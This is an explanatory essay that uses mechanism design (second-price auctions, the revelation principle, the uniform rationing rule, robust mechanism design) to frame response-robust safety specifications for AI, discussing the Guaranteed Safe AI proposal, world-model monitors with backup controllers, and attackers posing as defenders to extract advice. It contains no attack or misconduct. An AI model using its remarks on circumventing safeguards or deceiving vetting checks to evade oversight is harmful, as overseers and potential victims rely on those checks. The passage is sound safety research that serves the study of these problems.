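# Strategy-proofness and robust mechanism design as models for AI safety specifications

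## Guarantees that hold however people respond

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who act in their own interest and know things the rule-maker does not. Examples include auctions, voting systems and procedures for assigning children to schools. Economists usually start from a result they want, such as selling a painting to whoever values it most, and work backwards to rules that will produce it. Their strongest theorems guarantee the result whatever the participants want, believe or expect of one another.

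Guarantees of that kind are useful in AI safety because the more obvious way to prove a system safe relies on a model of how people behave, and the system can change that behavior. Suppose an AI system sets hourly electricity prices for 1,000 households on a line that can carry 3,000 kilowatts, and its engineers want to prove that it will never overload the line. They use a model of household demand built from years of data under a flat price. The model puts the highest possible load at 2,500 kilowatts, so the proof succeeds. Then the system starts to offer cheap power at two in the morning, and 600 owners of electric cars set their 7-kilowatt chargers to start at that time, which brings the load to 4,200 kilowatts. The proof's logic was valid, but its model described how households behaved under the flat price, which the AI had replaced. Proposals for formal proofs of AI safety, which check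 a system against a mathematical description of its surroundings (a world model), face the same difficulty wherever those surroundings include people.

The economist Robert Lucas stated the general problem, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The equations of an economic model summarise decisions that people made under particular policies. The best decision depends on the policy, so a new policy changes the equations. A model can therefore forecast well for years under one policy and still give no useful information about the effects of another.

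Lucas proposed estimating how behaviour varies with the policy rule, which he thought feasible only if governments announced their rules and people understood them. Mechanism designers can instead choose the rule so that the property they care about depends as little as possible on what people do.

### Mechanisms, messages and types

A mechanism is a rule that turns what participants do or report into an outcome. Leonid Hurwicz began the theory in 1960. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the public account of the Nobel prize he shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, describes his idea as a game in which participants send messages and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. The message space is the set of actions or reports that the mechanism's model allows a participant. In a sealed-bid auction it contains every sum of money, and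 for the households above it contains every pattern of electricity use that the wiring permits. A participant's type is what they privately know, usually their preferences, and the theory treats it as fixed before the mechanism runs.

A game form specifies the actions open to each participant and the outcome of each combination of actions, but not the participants' preferences. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, defined it as a game without utilities attached to outcomes. For example, a ballot paper and a counting rule make a game form, and adding the voters' preferences makes it a game. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, holds that game forms, rather than games, are the right way to represent electoral systems and constitutions. That seems right, since such rules have to work whatever the people living under them want.

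In symbols, participant i picks a message mᵢ, and the game form g assigns an outcome g(m) to the whole list of messages m. Write θᵢ for the participant's type, uᵢ for their utility and m₋ᵢ for everyone else's messages. A message mᵢ* is a dominant strategy if it is at least as good as any other, whatever the others do:

uᵢ(g(mᵢ*, m₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ), θᵢ) for every mᵢ and every m₋ᵢ.

The inequality allows ties, so a person may have several dominant strategies. That will cause some trouble below.

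### An auction in which honesty is safe

The standard example is an auction that the economist William Vickrey proposed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). As in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth 10 to Ana, 7 to Ben and 4 to Chloe, and all three bid those values, Ana wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

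To check whether Ana could do better with another bid, we only need to consider each possible value of the highest rival bid, because the other rival bids don't affect her result.

If the highest rival bid is below 10, an honest bid wins and Ana pays the amount of the rival's bid. Any other bid above the rival's wins at the same price, but a bid below it loses, and Ana misses the chance to buy the painting for less than it is worth to her. If the highest rival bid is above 10, an honest or lower bid loses and Ana gains nothing. A higher bid changes the result only if it beats the rival's, and then Ana pays more than 10 for a painting worth 10 to her. If the highest rival bid is exactly 10, Ana gains zero whether she wins or loses. The table gives Ana's gain from the honest bid of 10, an underbid of 8 and an overbid of 12.

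| Highest rival bid | Ana bids 10 | Ana bids 8 | Ana bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the honest bid does at least as well as the entries in the last two columns. The argument assumes nothing about Ben's and Chloe's values, honesty or good sense. The same reasoning applies to each of them, so bidding one's value is a dominant strategy.

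The second-price rule works because the winner pays exactly the lowest bid that would still have won. Making the price independent of the winner's own bid is not enough. Vickrey considered charging the third-highest bid and found that people would then bid above their values. With bids of 10, 7 and 4, Ben could raise his bid from 7 to 11, win, and pay 4 for a painting worth 7 to him.

Ana's choice is harder in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. A bid of 10 gains her nothing even if it wins, so she should bid less, and how much less depends on what she expects the others to bid. If she is sure that the top rival bid is 7, she should bid slightly over 7 and gain almost 3. If she is sure it is 4, she should bid slightly over 4 and gain almost 6, but she loses the painting if a rival has bid more than she did.

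Vickrey worked out the case where N bidders care only about their expected gain in money, each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some common maximum, and everybody knows all this. The auction then has only one equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone), in which each person bids (N−1)/N of their value. With three bidders that is two-thirds, so Ana bids 6.67, Ben 4.67 and Chloe 2.67. Ana still wins, and over many such auctions the seller's average price is the same as under the second-price rule.

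But if Ben has not worked out the equilibrium and bids 7, he beats Ana's 6.67 and the painting goes to the wrong person. Vickrey also showed that when bidders' values come from different ranges, the person who values the object less can win even when everyone plays the equilibrium.

The second-price guarantee holds only if bidders do not collude, as Vickrey recognized. A dishonest selling agent and Ana could show Ben her bid and pay him to keep quiet, and the price would drop from 7 to Chloe's 4. A seller who could see Ana's bid might also slip in a false bid of 9.9. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party hold and certify all the bids. Neither trick refutes the argument by cases, because both use moves that the model of the auction left out.

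### Why theorists study truthful reporting

The second-price auction is a direct mechanism, meaning that each participant's message is a report of their type. A direct mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is in each participant's interest. Economists use three versions of this condition.

- It is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or strategy-proof, if honesty is a dominant strategy, as in the second-price auction.
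- It is ex post incentive compatible if honesty is best for every combination of types, provided the others are honest.
- It is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty is best on average, given assumed beliefs about the others' types and provided the others are honest.

The ex post and dominant-strategy versions are equivalent when each person's utility depends only on their own type, because any report the others could make is then one that some honest person would make. They differ when one person's information affects how much the outcome is worth to someone else. The Bayesian version requires the designer to know much more. *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) points out that a designer can construct such a mechanism only by knowing the probabilities that participants assign to one another's characteristics.

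Most real institutions are not direct mechanisms. People haggle, bid in rounds, fill in forms strategically and hold things back. Theorists can still consider only honest reporting because of the revelation principle. Whatever a mechanism achieves in equilibrium, some direct mechanism also achieves in an equilibrium where everyone reports honestly. Gibbard gave the first version, for dominant strategies, and several economists extended it to Bayesian equilibrium later in the 1970s.

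To prove this, suppose a broker offers to bid for Ana in the first-price auction. She tells the broker her value, and the broker bids two-thirds of it. If two-thirds of her true value was her best bid, she does best to tell the broker the truth, because a lie could only lead to a different bid, which she could have placed herself and which would have served her no better. Now suppose everyone has such a broker, and count the brokers as part of the mechanism. If s*(θ) is the list of strategies that people of types θ would have played under the old rules g, the new direct mechanism is h(θ) = g(s*(θ)). It yields the same outcome, and honesty is now an equilibrium. If the old strategies were dominant, honesty is dominant too.

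The revelation principle is most useful for proving that a result is impossible. If no direct mechanism with honest reporting can produce the result, no mechanism can, however many rounds it has or however clever its design. A theorist therefore needs to check only one manageable class of mechanisms, rather than every institution anyone might invent. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes this as converting a game-theoretic problem into a decision-theoretic one.

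The direct mechanism may still be unsafe to use, because it may have equilibria other than honesty. Dasgupta and colleagues give a two-person example in which the original mechanism always ends in an acceptable outcome. In the direct version, each person has a lie that is also a dominant strategy, tied with the truth. If both people tell these lies, the outcome is unacceptable. The example requires people to be indifferent between some outcomes, and for dominant strategies the problem disappears when everyone's preferences are strict.

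Incentive compatibility does not guarantee honest reports in Bayesian mechanisms. Hammond (1989), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, recalls a finding by Demski and Sappington about two agents who work for the same principal and know about each other. Under some incentive-compatible schemes, both agents can do better by moving together to a dishonest equilibrium. Hammond objects that people often read the revelation principle as a sufficient condition for a mechanism to work, when it is only a necessary one.

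### From mechanism to AI policy

The theory carries over to an AI system if we treat the AI's policy (its rule for acting on what it observes) as the mechanism, the people it affects as the participants, and the safety property as a set of acceptable outcomes.

In the electricity system, messages are whatever households do that the AI observes or that changes the outcome, such as drawing power, setting timers and filling in forms. A household's type is what it wants the power for. An outcome fully specifies how much power each household gets, at what price, and the load on the line.

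Economists already have a formal way to express a safety property. A social choice function assigns one desired outcome to each combination of types, θ, and a social choice correspondence assigns a set of acceptable outcomes, F(θ). The correspondence suits safety better because a safety requirement usually rules out some outcomes and doesn't distinguish among the rest. Dasgupta and colleagues say that a mechanism implements such a rule if, for every combination of types, it has at least one equilibrium and all its equilibrium outcomes are acceptable. With an AI policy in place of the mechanism, this definition is already a kind of safety specification, and it covers every population of users the engineers have allowed for.

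Some safety properties do not depend on people's types. For example, whether the load stays below 3,000 kilowatts can be judged without knowing what anyone wants. Other properties do depend on types. Which outcomes satisfy "no household with a home dialysis machine loses power" depends on who has a machine, and people's reports may be the AI's only way to find out.

The substitution is not perfect. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that each participant knows the mechanism's precise form, but people who live with an AI system may have only a rough idea of its policy. The theory also takes types as given, which is reasonable for a one-off auction but much less reasonable for a system that talks to people every day.

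### Three strengths of guarantee

A response-robust specification is a safety property that must hold for every human response in a stated set, not just the predicted one. Its usefulness depends on the set, and mechanism design suggests three choices of set.

The strongest guarantee covers every possible message, so g(m) is acceptable for all m. If each of the 1,000 households has a circuit breaker that trips at 3 kilowatts, the line never carries more than 3,000 kilowatts, whether people are selfish, confused or trying to cause a blackout. Similarly, the second-price auction never sells the painting twice, and the winner never pays more than their own bid. Such a guarantee holds regardless of what people want or how well they reason, but only if the message space includes everything they can do. The proof doesn't cover a household that bypasses its breaker.

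Every-message guarantees are hard to get when the safety property depends on types. If anyone can send any message, the outcome g(m) has to be acceptable for every combination of types that might lie behind m. It must therefore belong to all the sets F(θ) at once, and often no outcome does. Suppose a shortage leaves enough power for 500 of 1,000 households, and at most 100 have a dialysis machine. An AI that knew which households had machines could easily keep their power on. But if all 1,000 claim to have one, any choice of 500 leaves out 500 others, and a household with a machine may be among them. No policy that relies on these claims can guarantee power to every household with a machine, whatever messages are sent.

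A guarantee in dominant strategies is weaker than one that holds for every message. It requires that each person have a dominant strategy whatever their preferences, and that the outcome be acceptable when everyone plays one. The second-price auction guarantees in this sense that the painting goes to the person who values it most. This can fail when someone doesn't play a dominant strategy. If Ben bids 12 by mistake, he wins instead of Ana and pays 10 for a painting worth 7 to him.

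The guarantee holds only if people know what they want, see which strategy is dominant (or trust someone who tells them), and act without colluding. If some people have several dominant strategies, the designer must either check them all or assume that people choose the honest one. The guarantee does not depend on what participants believe, so it satisfies the economist Robert Wilson's advice that rules should not depend on the designer knowing those beliefs. Dasgupta and colleagues say that the planner needs to understand nothing about people's psychology "beyond a basic self-interest". They also warn that in far too many economic settings no such mechanism gives satisfactory results.

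The weakest of the three guarantees holds only at a predicted equilibrium, as with the two-thirds rule in the first-price auction. The designer needs to be right about people's preferences, their beliefs and which equilibrium they will reach. Standard equilibrium theory, as Hammond describes it, also assumes that all the players know almost everything about the game, including the strategies the others will play. Dominant strategies are one of the few cases in which players need to know much less.

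Even well-informed people may settle on an equilibrium the designer did not intend. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* gives the example of double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both submit bids. These auctions tend to have many equilibria, including some in which hardly anyone trades. An ex post guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium guarantee but weaker than a dominant-strategy one, since it holds even when people are quite wrong about one another's types, as long as they expect one another to be honest.

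The engineers' original proof for the electricity system is weaker than even an equilibrium guarantee. An equilibrium guarantee is based on a prediction of what people would do under the new rule, given what they want and believe. The engineers instead used a demand model built from households' behavior under a flat price, and assumed without justification that households would behave the same way under the AI's prices.

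## A proposal to verify AI against every human behaviour in a set

An engineer who distrusts any single prediction of how people will behave can try to prove the safety property for a whole range of behaviour. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, as part of a wider plan for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance, because testers may miss a failure that users later find. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

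The plan has three parts. The world model has to include the effects of the AI's own actions. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model takes the current state of the world and an action by the AI, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set can be a single distribution, which is an ordinary probabilistic forecast, but if the modeller chooses not to narrow it to one, a guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set.

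### What the proposal assumes about people

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. At Level 0 there is no explicit model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, but because the safety property holds in every possible world.

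Engineers can mix levels within one system, for example by treating its sensors at Level 5, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that nobody can treat social phenomena that rigorously. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence.

They suggest leaving human behaviour nondeterministic. The world model lists possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification for every combination.

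They give a good example of why the list matters, although they use it to criticise testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But as human drivers get used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the estimate may no longer hold. A proof would fail in the same way if its list of behaviours came from the same million miles.

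*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) raises the same problem for robots, since people change what they do in response to a robot's path. It recommends building a model of people's thoughts and intentions into the world model. That may help a robot plan, but it reintroduces the kind of behavioural model that Dalrymple and colleagues doubted anyone could make both accurate and interpretable.

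### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Dalrymple also directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

The programme changed course in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay a specialist team to develop seemed likely to arrive anyway. ARIA put the money into general tools for modelling and proof instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also cancelled a second round of projects on computer-controlled physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora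 Ammann took over as director.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The thesis still lists energy dispatch as a possible application, and it includes mechanism design among the fields that might help people agree on acceptable risks. That use of mechanism design would help people choose a specification, but someone would still have to prove that the specification holds when people respond to the AI.

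World models remain difficult to build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described verifiable models of an AI's effects as "challenging to construct", and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presented them as a vision for the next generation of AI agents. Producing proofs is getting easier much faster than building world models. Ammann expects that as this continues, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and the set of human behaviours is one of those assumptions.

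### The specification and its trade-off

Write π for the AI's policy and b = (b₁, …, bₙ) for a behaviour profile, which gives each of n people a complete plan for what to do in every situation they might face. Such a plan can include adapting to the AI. Let o(π, b) be the outcome, S the set of safe outcomes, and B the set of profiles that the engineers allow for. The specification is then:

o(π, b) ∈ S for every b in B.

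If the outcome depends partly on chance, the engineers can instead require it to be safe with at least some fixed probability for every b in B. Either way, a single policy must work for all the profiles. Having a different safe policy for each profile isn't enough, because the AI doesn't know in advance which profile it faces.

Adding profiles to B can only reduce the number of policies that pass. Suppose a self-driving car must never collide with another vehicle. If B contains everything that human drivers could physically do, it includes a driver who swerves into the car's path too late for it to stop. The only policies that pass are then those that keep the car out of traffic, such as leaving it in the garage.

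The engineers could remove the late swerve from B, and then other things drivers rarely do, until the proof succeeds. But they would be judging what is rare from records of past driving, so B would in effect become a broader version of the old behavioural model. If drivers learn that self-driving cars always brake, and start cutting in front of them, the traffic may no longer match any profile in B, in which case the proof would guarantee nothing.

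Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which a monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong and hands control to a simpler backup system that relies on weaker assumptions. This could work well with drivers who change their habits slowly. They also note that if the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%. It is hard to see how anyone would estimate ε when the AI's own conduct makes the model wrong.

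They reply to sceptics that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. This is a fair point, and it makes the choice of B more important.

### Choosing the set from people's interests

Strategy-proofness offers a middle way, in which B depends on what people want. As before, θ is the list of everyone's types and F(θ) the set of acceptable outcomes. Let D(π, θ) be the set of profiles in which each person plays a dominant strategy under the policy π. The specification becomes:

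o(π, b) ∈ F(θ) for every θ and every b in D(π, θ).

The set D(π, θ) depends on the policy. If the engineers change the AI's rules, they work out again what is in each person's interest, rather than assuming that people will keep the habits they formed under the old rules. This deals with the problem Lucas described, as long as people's preferences stay the same. The formula doesn't include people's beliefs.

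In exchange, the engineers have to assume that people recognise and pursue their interests, and to show that D(π, θ) is never empty. If the set were empty, the formula would be true automatically and guarantee nothing.

Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition allows this approach, since the set of possible next events may depend on what the AI has done. The definition doesn't specify which events belong in the set, and mechanism design can help engineers choose them.

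### Rationing 100 units of power

Suppose an AI has 100 units of power to divide among three sites that need 30, 40 and 50. It can't observe their needs, so it asks the sites. The needs add up to 120, so an obvious response is to scale every claim down by the same proportion. The sites then get 25, 33.3 and 41.7.

Under this proportional rule, the first site can get everything it needs by exaggerating. If it claims c while the others are honest, it receives 100c/(c + 90), which equals 30 when c is about 38.6. The other two sites' shares then drop to 31.1 and 38.9.

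The second site can do the same. If the first claims 38.6 and the third claims 50, the second gets its full 40 by claiming about 59. The first site then gets only 26.1 and must inflate its claim further. Each site's best claim depends on what it expects the others to claim, so the engineers would again need a model of people's beliefs.

The uniform rule gives each site the smaller of its claim and a common cap, which is set so that the total comes to 100. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each site gets what it claims. Here the cap is 35, so the first site gets the 30 it claimed and the other two get 35 each.

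| Site | Need | Proportional, all honest | Proportional, first site claims 38.6 | Uniform, all honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 40 | 33.3 | 31.1 | 35 |
| Third | 50 | 41.7 | 38.9 | 35 |

The uniform rule is strategy-proof as long as each site wants to get as close as possible to its need. The first site already has what it wants. If the second site claims 60 instead of 40, the cap stays at 35, so the second site gains nothing. If it claims 34, it gets only 34. The same reasoning works for any claims by the others, because a site that has hit the cap can't raise it by claiming more.

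Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that the uniform rule is the only one that is strategy-proof, efficient and anonymous. He assumed that each person has an ideal amount and likes an allotment less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. Efficiency here means that nobody gets more than their ideal when there is too little to go round, or less than their ideal when there is too much. Anonymity means that people's identities don't affect their allotments.

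The main step in Sprumont's proof considers one person at a time and shows that, under any efficient and strategy-proof rule, the other people's reports set a lower and an upper limit on that person's share. The person gets their ideal amount if it lies between the limits and the nearest limit if it doesn't. Similarly, in the second-price auction, the other bids set the price at which Ana can buy the painting. Because the rule must also be anonymous, it has to calculate everyone's limits in the same way, and there is only one way to do this that makes the shares add up to the total.

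A strategy-proof rule doesn't necessarily protect anyone in particular. The AI could let the sites choose in a fixed order, each taking what it needs from what is left. No site would have a reason to lie. But if the third site chose first and the second chose next, they would take 50 and 40, leaving 10 for the first site. The rule is also efficient, but it lacks anonymity.

Relaxing strategy-proofness doesn't necessarily give the engineers more choice. In *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule*, Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2024) require only that no lie be obviously profitable. A lie is obviously profitable if every result it could bring is better for the liar than some possible result of honesty. They add three conditions: the rule must be efficient, it must give an equal share to anyone whose ideal is exactly that amount, and it must be consistent, so that if some people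 leave with their allotments, the rule gives those who remain the same as before. Only the uniform rule meets all four conditions.

If the AI rations both power and water, it can apply the uniform rule to each separately. *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) shows that this stays strategy-proof but is no longer efficient, so another division may be better for some sites and worse for none. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, extended Sprumont's result to problems with joint limits on the shares. For two to six people, there is still only one efficient, symmetric and strategy-proof rule, provided the limits apply to everyone alike, which excludes a power grid with a thin cable to one site.

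### Who has to tell the truth

Only some safety properties of the uniform rule depend on the sites' honesty. For example, the total drawn never exceeds 100 units, whatever the sites claim, as long as no site can physically draw more than its allotment. The same is true of the proportional rule.

Now suppose the first site is a hospital, and the engineers want to guarantee that any site needing no more than an equal share, 33.3 units, gets all it needs. The hospital gets this guarantee if it reports its need truthfully, whatever the other sites report. The cap can't be below 33.3, because the three sites would then receive less than 100 units between them, and the rule doesn't allow the AI to leave power unused during a shortage. A hospital that claims 30 therefore gets 30, even if the other two sites claim 100 each, and they get 35 each. Under the proportional rule, the same claims would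 leave the hospital with 13.

This kind of guarantee is useful because it depends only on the honesty of the person it protects. Strategy-proofness gives the hospital a reason to report its need honestly, whatever it thinks of its neighbours, though the hospital still has to know what its need is.

Other properties depend on every site reporting its true need. Suppose the engineers want no power to be wasted during a shortage. If the second site needs only 32 units but claims 40 by mistake, it gets 35 and wastes 3, while the third site gets 35 when it could have had 38.

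None of these guarantees prevents a site from raising its real need. Suppose the hospital finds its supply so reliable that it installs new equipment and needs 45 units. It reports this honestly, the cap falls to 33.3, and every site gets 33.3. The hospital can't run all its equipment, and the second site loses 1.7 units although nothing about it has changed. The uniform rule has worked as it should under Sprumont's theorem, but the theorem takes needs as given, and here the AI's reliability helped to raise the hospital's need.

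A site can also act outside the message space. Suppose the third site registers as two sites that need 25 units each. The AI now receives reports of 30, 40, 25 and 25, and the cap falls to 25. The third site collects 50 units in total, and the hospital gets 25 although it honestly reported 30. The guarantee for small needs still holds as the engineers wrote it, but it no longer covers the hospital's need, because an equal share among four sites is only 25.

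The assumption about preferences would fail if the hospital could sell spare power, because it would then want more than its 30 units. It could claim 35, get 33.3 and have 3.3 to sell.

### When attackers and defenders read the same advice

The power sites want different amounts, and the uniform rule uses that difference to make honest reporting in each site's interest. But AI developers often deal with people who want exactly the same thing for opposite purposes. A specification might require an AI to help everyone who is defending against an attack and nobody who is planning one. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether an AI could do this without knowing who is asking.

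In the proposal's main model, a defender and an attacker play a game once. A table known to both gives the result of each pair of actions, and whatever one gains the other loses. Finding the best strategy in a large table can take more computation than either player can manage, but the AI has no such limit. It publishes advice that both players can read and understand, and the advice can't depend on which of them asked for it.

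Mattsson and colleagues prove that two modest-sounding aims are then incompatible. One is that the advice should always enable the defender to work out their best strategy. The other is that there should be at least one game in which the attacker still can't work out theirs. The theorem assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. (It leaves out games with certain coincidences among the payoffs, which are rare.)

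In the proof, the attacker reads the same advice and so can also work out the defender's best strategy. From that strategy, the attacker can tell which of the defender's actions matter and which replies do best against them. The attacker then only has to solve linear equations to find the mixture of those replies that leaves the defender indifferent among the actions that matter. The trade-off is real only if solving these games from scratch is harder than solving linear equations, which computer scientists believe but have not proved.

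The result measures harm by what the attacker can compute, so it is less alarming than it may sound. In these games, the defender's best strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the attacker does. A defender who follows the advice keeps that guarantee even if the attacker has read it too, and loses only the chance to profit from the attacker's mistakes. The danger is greater for a defender who never sees the advice.

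Specifications that cover all users are difficult because users' intentions are private types and their requests are messages. An attacker can send any request that a defender can, so the reply has to be acceptable for both. Strategy-proofness doesn't help, because an attacker gains nothing by admitting to being one.

Mattsson and colleagues suggest finding out who is asking, either by vetting users or by asking follow-up questions that a genuine defender could answer more easily than an attacker. They warn that attackers may invent experiences or behave well for several rounds if the advice is worth the trouble. Such checks therefore work only if pretending takes an attacker more effort than the advice is worth.

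Another solution is for the AI to disclose only some of what it knows. In a second model, the AI knows which of four equally likely situations the players are in, but the players don't. In two of the situations only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two only the attacker's does. A player who knows the situation and whose choice matters can always win. If the AI announces the situation every time, each player wins half the time, which is no better for the defender than silence. If it announces the situation only when the defender's choice matters, the defender always wins in those situations and wins half the time in the others, or three-quarters of the time overall. The AI can do this without knowing who is listening, but it has to know which facts help which side.

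Even private advice to the right person can backfire when the two players' interests are not exactly opposed. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which the defender can guess a hidden fact or decline to guess. Without the AI, the defender declines and gets a payoff of 3. If the AI privately reveals the fact, the defender guesses, because guessing correctly is worth one point more than declining, whatever the attacker does. But the attacker knows that the AI will reveal the fact, so it switches to a different move, and the defender gets only 2.

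## Wilson's doctrine and rules that do not depend on beliefs

Under the uniform rule, the engineers don't need to know what the power sites believe about one another. In the 1970s and 1980s, theorists often assumed that participants assign particular probabilities to one another's types, and built the rules around those probabilities. Robert Wilson objected to this in *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (1987).

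His objection concerns common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Wilson thought game theory was well suited to studying rules of trade because traders often have common knowledge of the rules, as when an auctioneer reads them aloud to the whole room. But theorists also assumed common knowledge of things that nobody announces, such as the probability one bidder assigns to another's preferences. Wilson argued that "only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality." Economists call this view the Wilson doctrine.

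Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, note that Wilson had already asked for "belief-free" trading rules in 1985. They think that because his point was neglected, the mechanisms that were best in theory were often too complicated or too sensitive to use, so practitioners chose simpler ones that seemed worse in theory.

### An auction that leaves the bidders nothing

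The best-known example of what Wilson opposed is Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean's 1988 result that a seller who knows how bidders' values are correlated can often take the whole gain from trade. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) gives a two-buyer version, which works as follows when values run from 0 to 100.

With probability one half, Ana and Ben value a painting at the same amount, which could be anywhere in the range. Otherwise their values are independent. Each knows only their own value, and neither knows which case they are in. The higher bidder gets the painting and pays their own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. To take part, each must also accept a side bet with the seller, in which each receives 100 if the two bids are identical and pays 100 if they differ.

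Suppose Ana's value is 80. If she and Ben both bid honestly, she gains nothing from the painting, because she pays 80 for it when she wins. Their bids match half the time, so the bet costs her nothing on average. If she bids 40 instead, she wins only if Ben's value is independent of hers and below 40, which happens 20% of the time. Her average gain on the painting is then 8, but her bid has no chance of matching Ben's, so she loses 100 on the bet.

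Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the seller receives the higher of the two values every time, an average of 58.3. A second-price auction with no minimum price would bring in 41.7.

The side bet works because each value comes with a different belief about the other person's value. Someone who values the painting at 80 thinks there is an even chance that the other person's value is exactly 80, and someone who values it at 60 thinks the same about 60. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano explain in *Robust virtual implementation* (2013) that the planner can then infer people's preferences by getting them to reveal their beliefs. Zvika Neeman showed in 2004 that the method fails if beliefs and values do not correspond one to one.

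It also fails if the seller is slightly wrong about the beliefs. If Ana thinks the chance of a match is 49%, the bet costs her 2 on average and she does not take part. If Ben thinks so too, the seller sells nothing. The seller could leave a margin by paying 110 for a match, which would bring in anyone who put the chance above 47.6%. But that gives away 10 on average if the true chance is 50%. To choose the margin, the seller also has to know how wrong the assumed beliefs might be.

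The damage is greater if Ana and Ben find out whether their values are the same. If the values match, both accept the bet and collect 100 each, while the seller gets only 50 on average for the painting. If the values differ, both stay away. Across the two cases, the seller loses 75 on average. In a second-price auction, the same discovery would give neither of them a reason to change their bid.

Carroll points out that Crémer and McLean used such auctions to show theorists that the usual assumptions led to absurd results, and did not recommend using the auctions.

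In the auction, the small error keeps people away but does not make them lie. In another of Carroll's examples, it also makes them lie. A buyer and a seller agree to trade a good that does not exist yet. It will be worth 60 to the buyer if its quality is high and 40 if it is low, and they want the price to be 30 for high quality and 20 for low. Both will see the quality, but a court can't check it. John Moore and Rafael Repullo proposed a solution to such problems in 1988. The buyer reports the quality, and the seller can challenge a report of low quality. If the seller does, the buyer has to pay a large fine and may buy the good at 55. If the quality is high, the buyer accepts, because 60 is more than 55. The seller therefore has a reason to challenge a false report, and the threat of a challenge keeps the buyer honest.

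Suppose the buyer and seller each have a small chance of misjudging the quality. If the seller saw high quality but a buyer she expects to be honest reports "low", she concludes that one of them is mistaken but can't tell which. If both errors are equally likely, the good is worth 50 on average, so the buyer would refuse to pay 55. The seller is better off accepting 20. But if she won't challenge, a buyer who saw high quality can safely report that it was low.

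### Rules that work whatever people believe

Bergemann and Morris's *Robust mechanism design* (2005) turns Wilson's advice into a mathematical question. It divides a person's type into two parts. The payoff type, θᵢ, is what the person knows about preferences, their own or other people's. The belief type is what they believe about other people's payoff types, about other people's beliefs, and so on.

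A type space lists the types that each person might have and gives each type a payoff type and a belief about the others' types. Crémer and McLean's type space is small, with one belief for each value. John Harsanyi showed in the 1960s that assuming less common knowledge amounts to using a larger type space. A designer who assumes nothing about beliefs must therefore find rules that work on every type space.

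As before, let F(θ) be the set of acceptable outcomes when the payoff types are θ. Suppose that on every type space, some mechanism has an equilibrium whose outcomes are always acceptable. Must there be an ex post incentive compatible rule that picks one outcome f(θ) from each F(θ)?

Conversely, an ex post rule works on every type space. If honesty is best against every combination of the others' payoff types, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities a person assigns to those combinations.

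The answer to the original question is yes if F(θ) contains only one outcome, so that F is a social choice function. To see why, choose any combination of payoff types for everyone except Ana, and call it θ₋ᵢ. Some type space includes an Ana who is certain that the others have exactly those types. Honesty must be best for her there, so for every false report θᵢ′,

uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θ).

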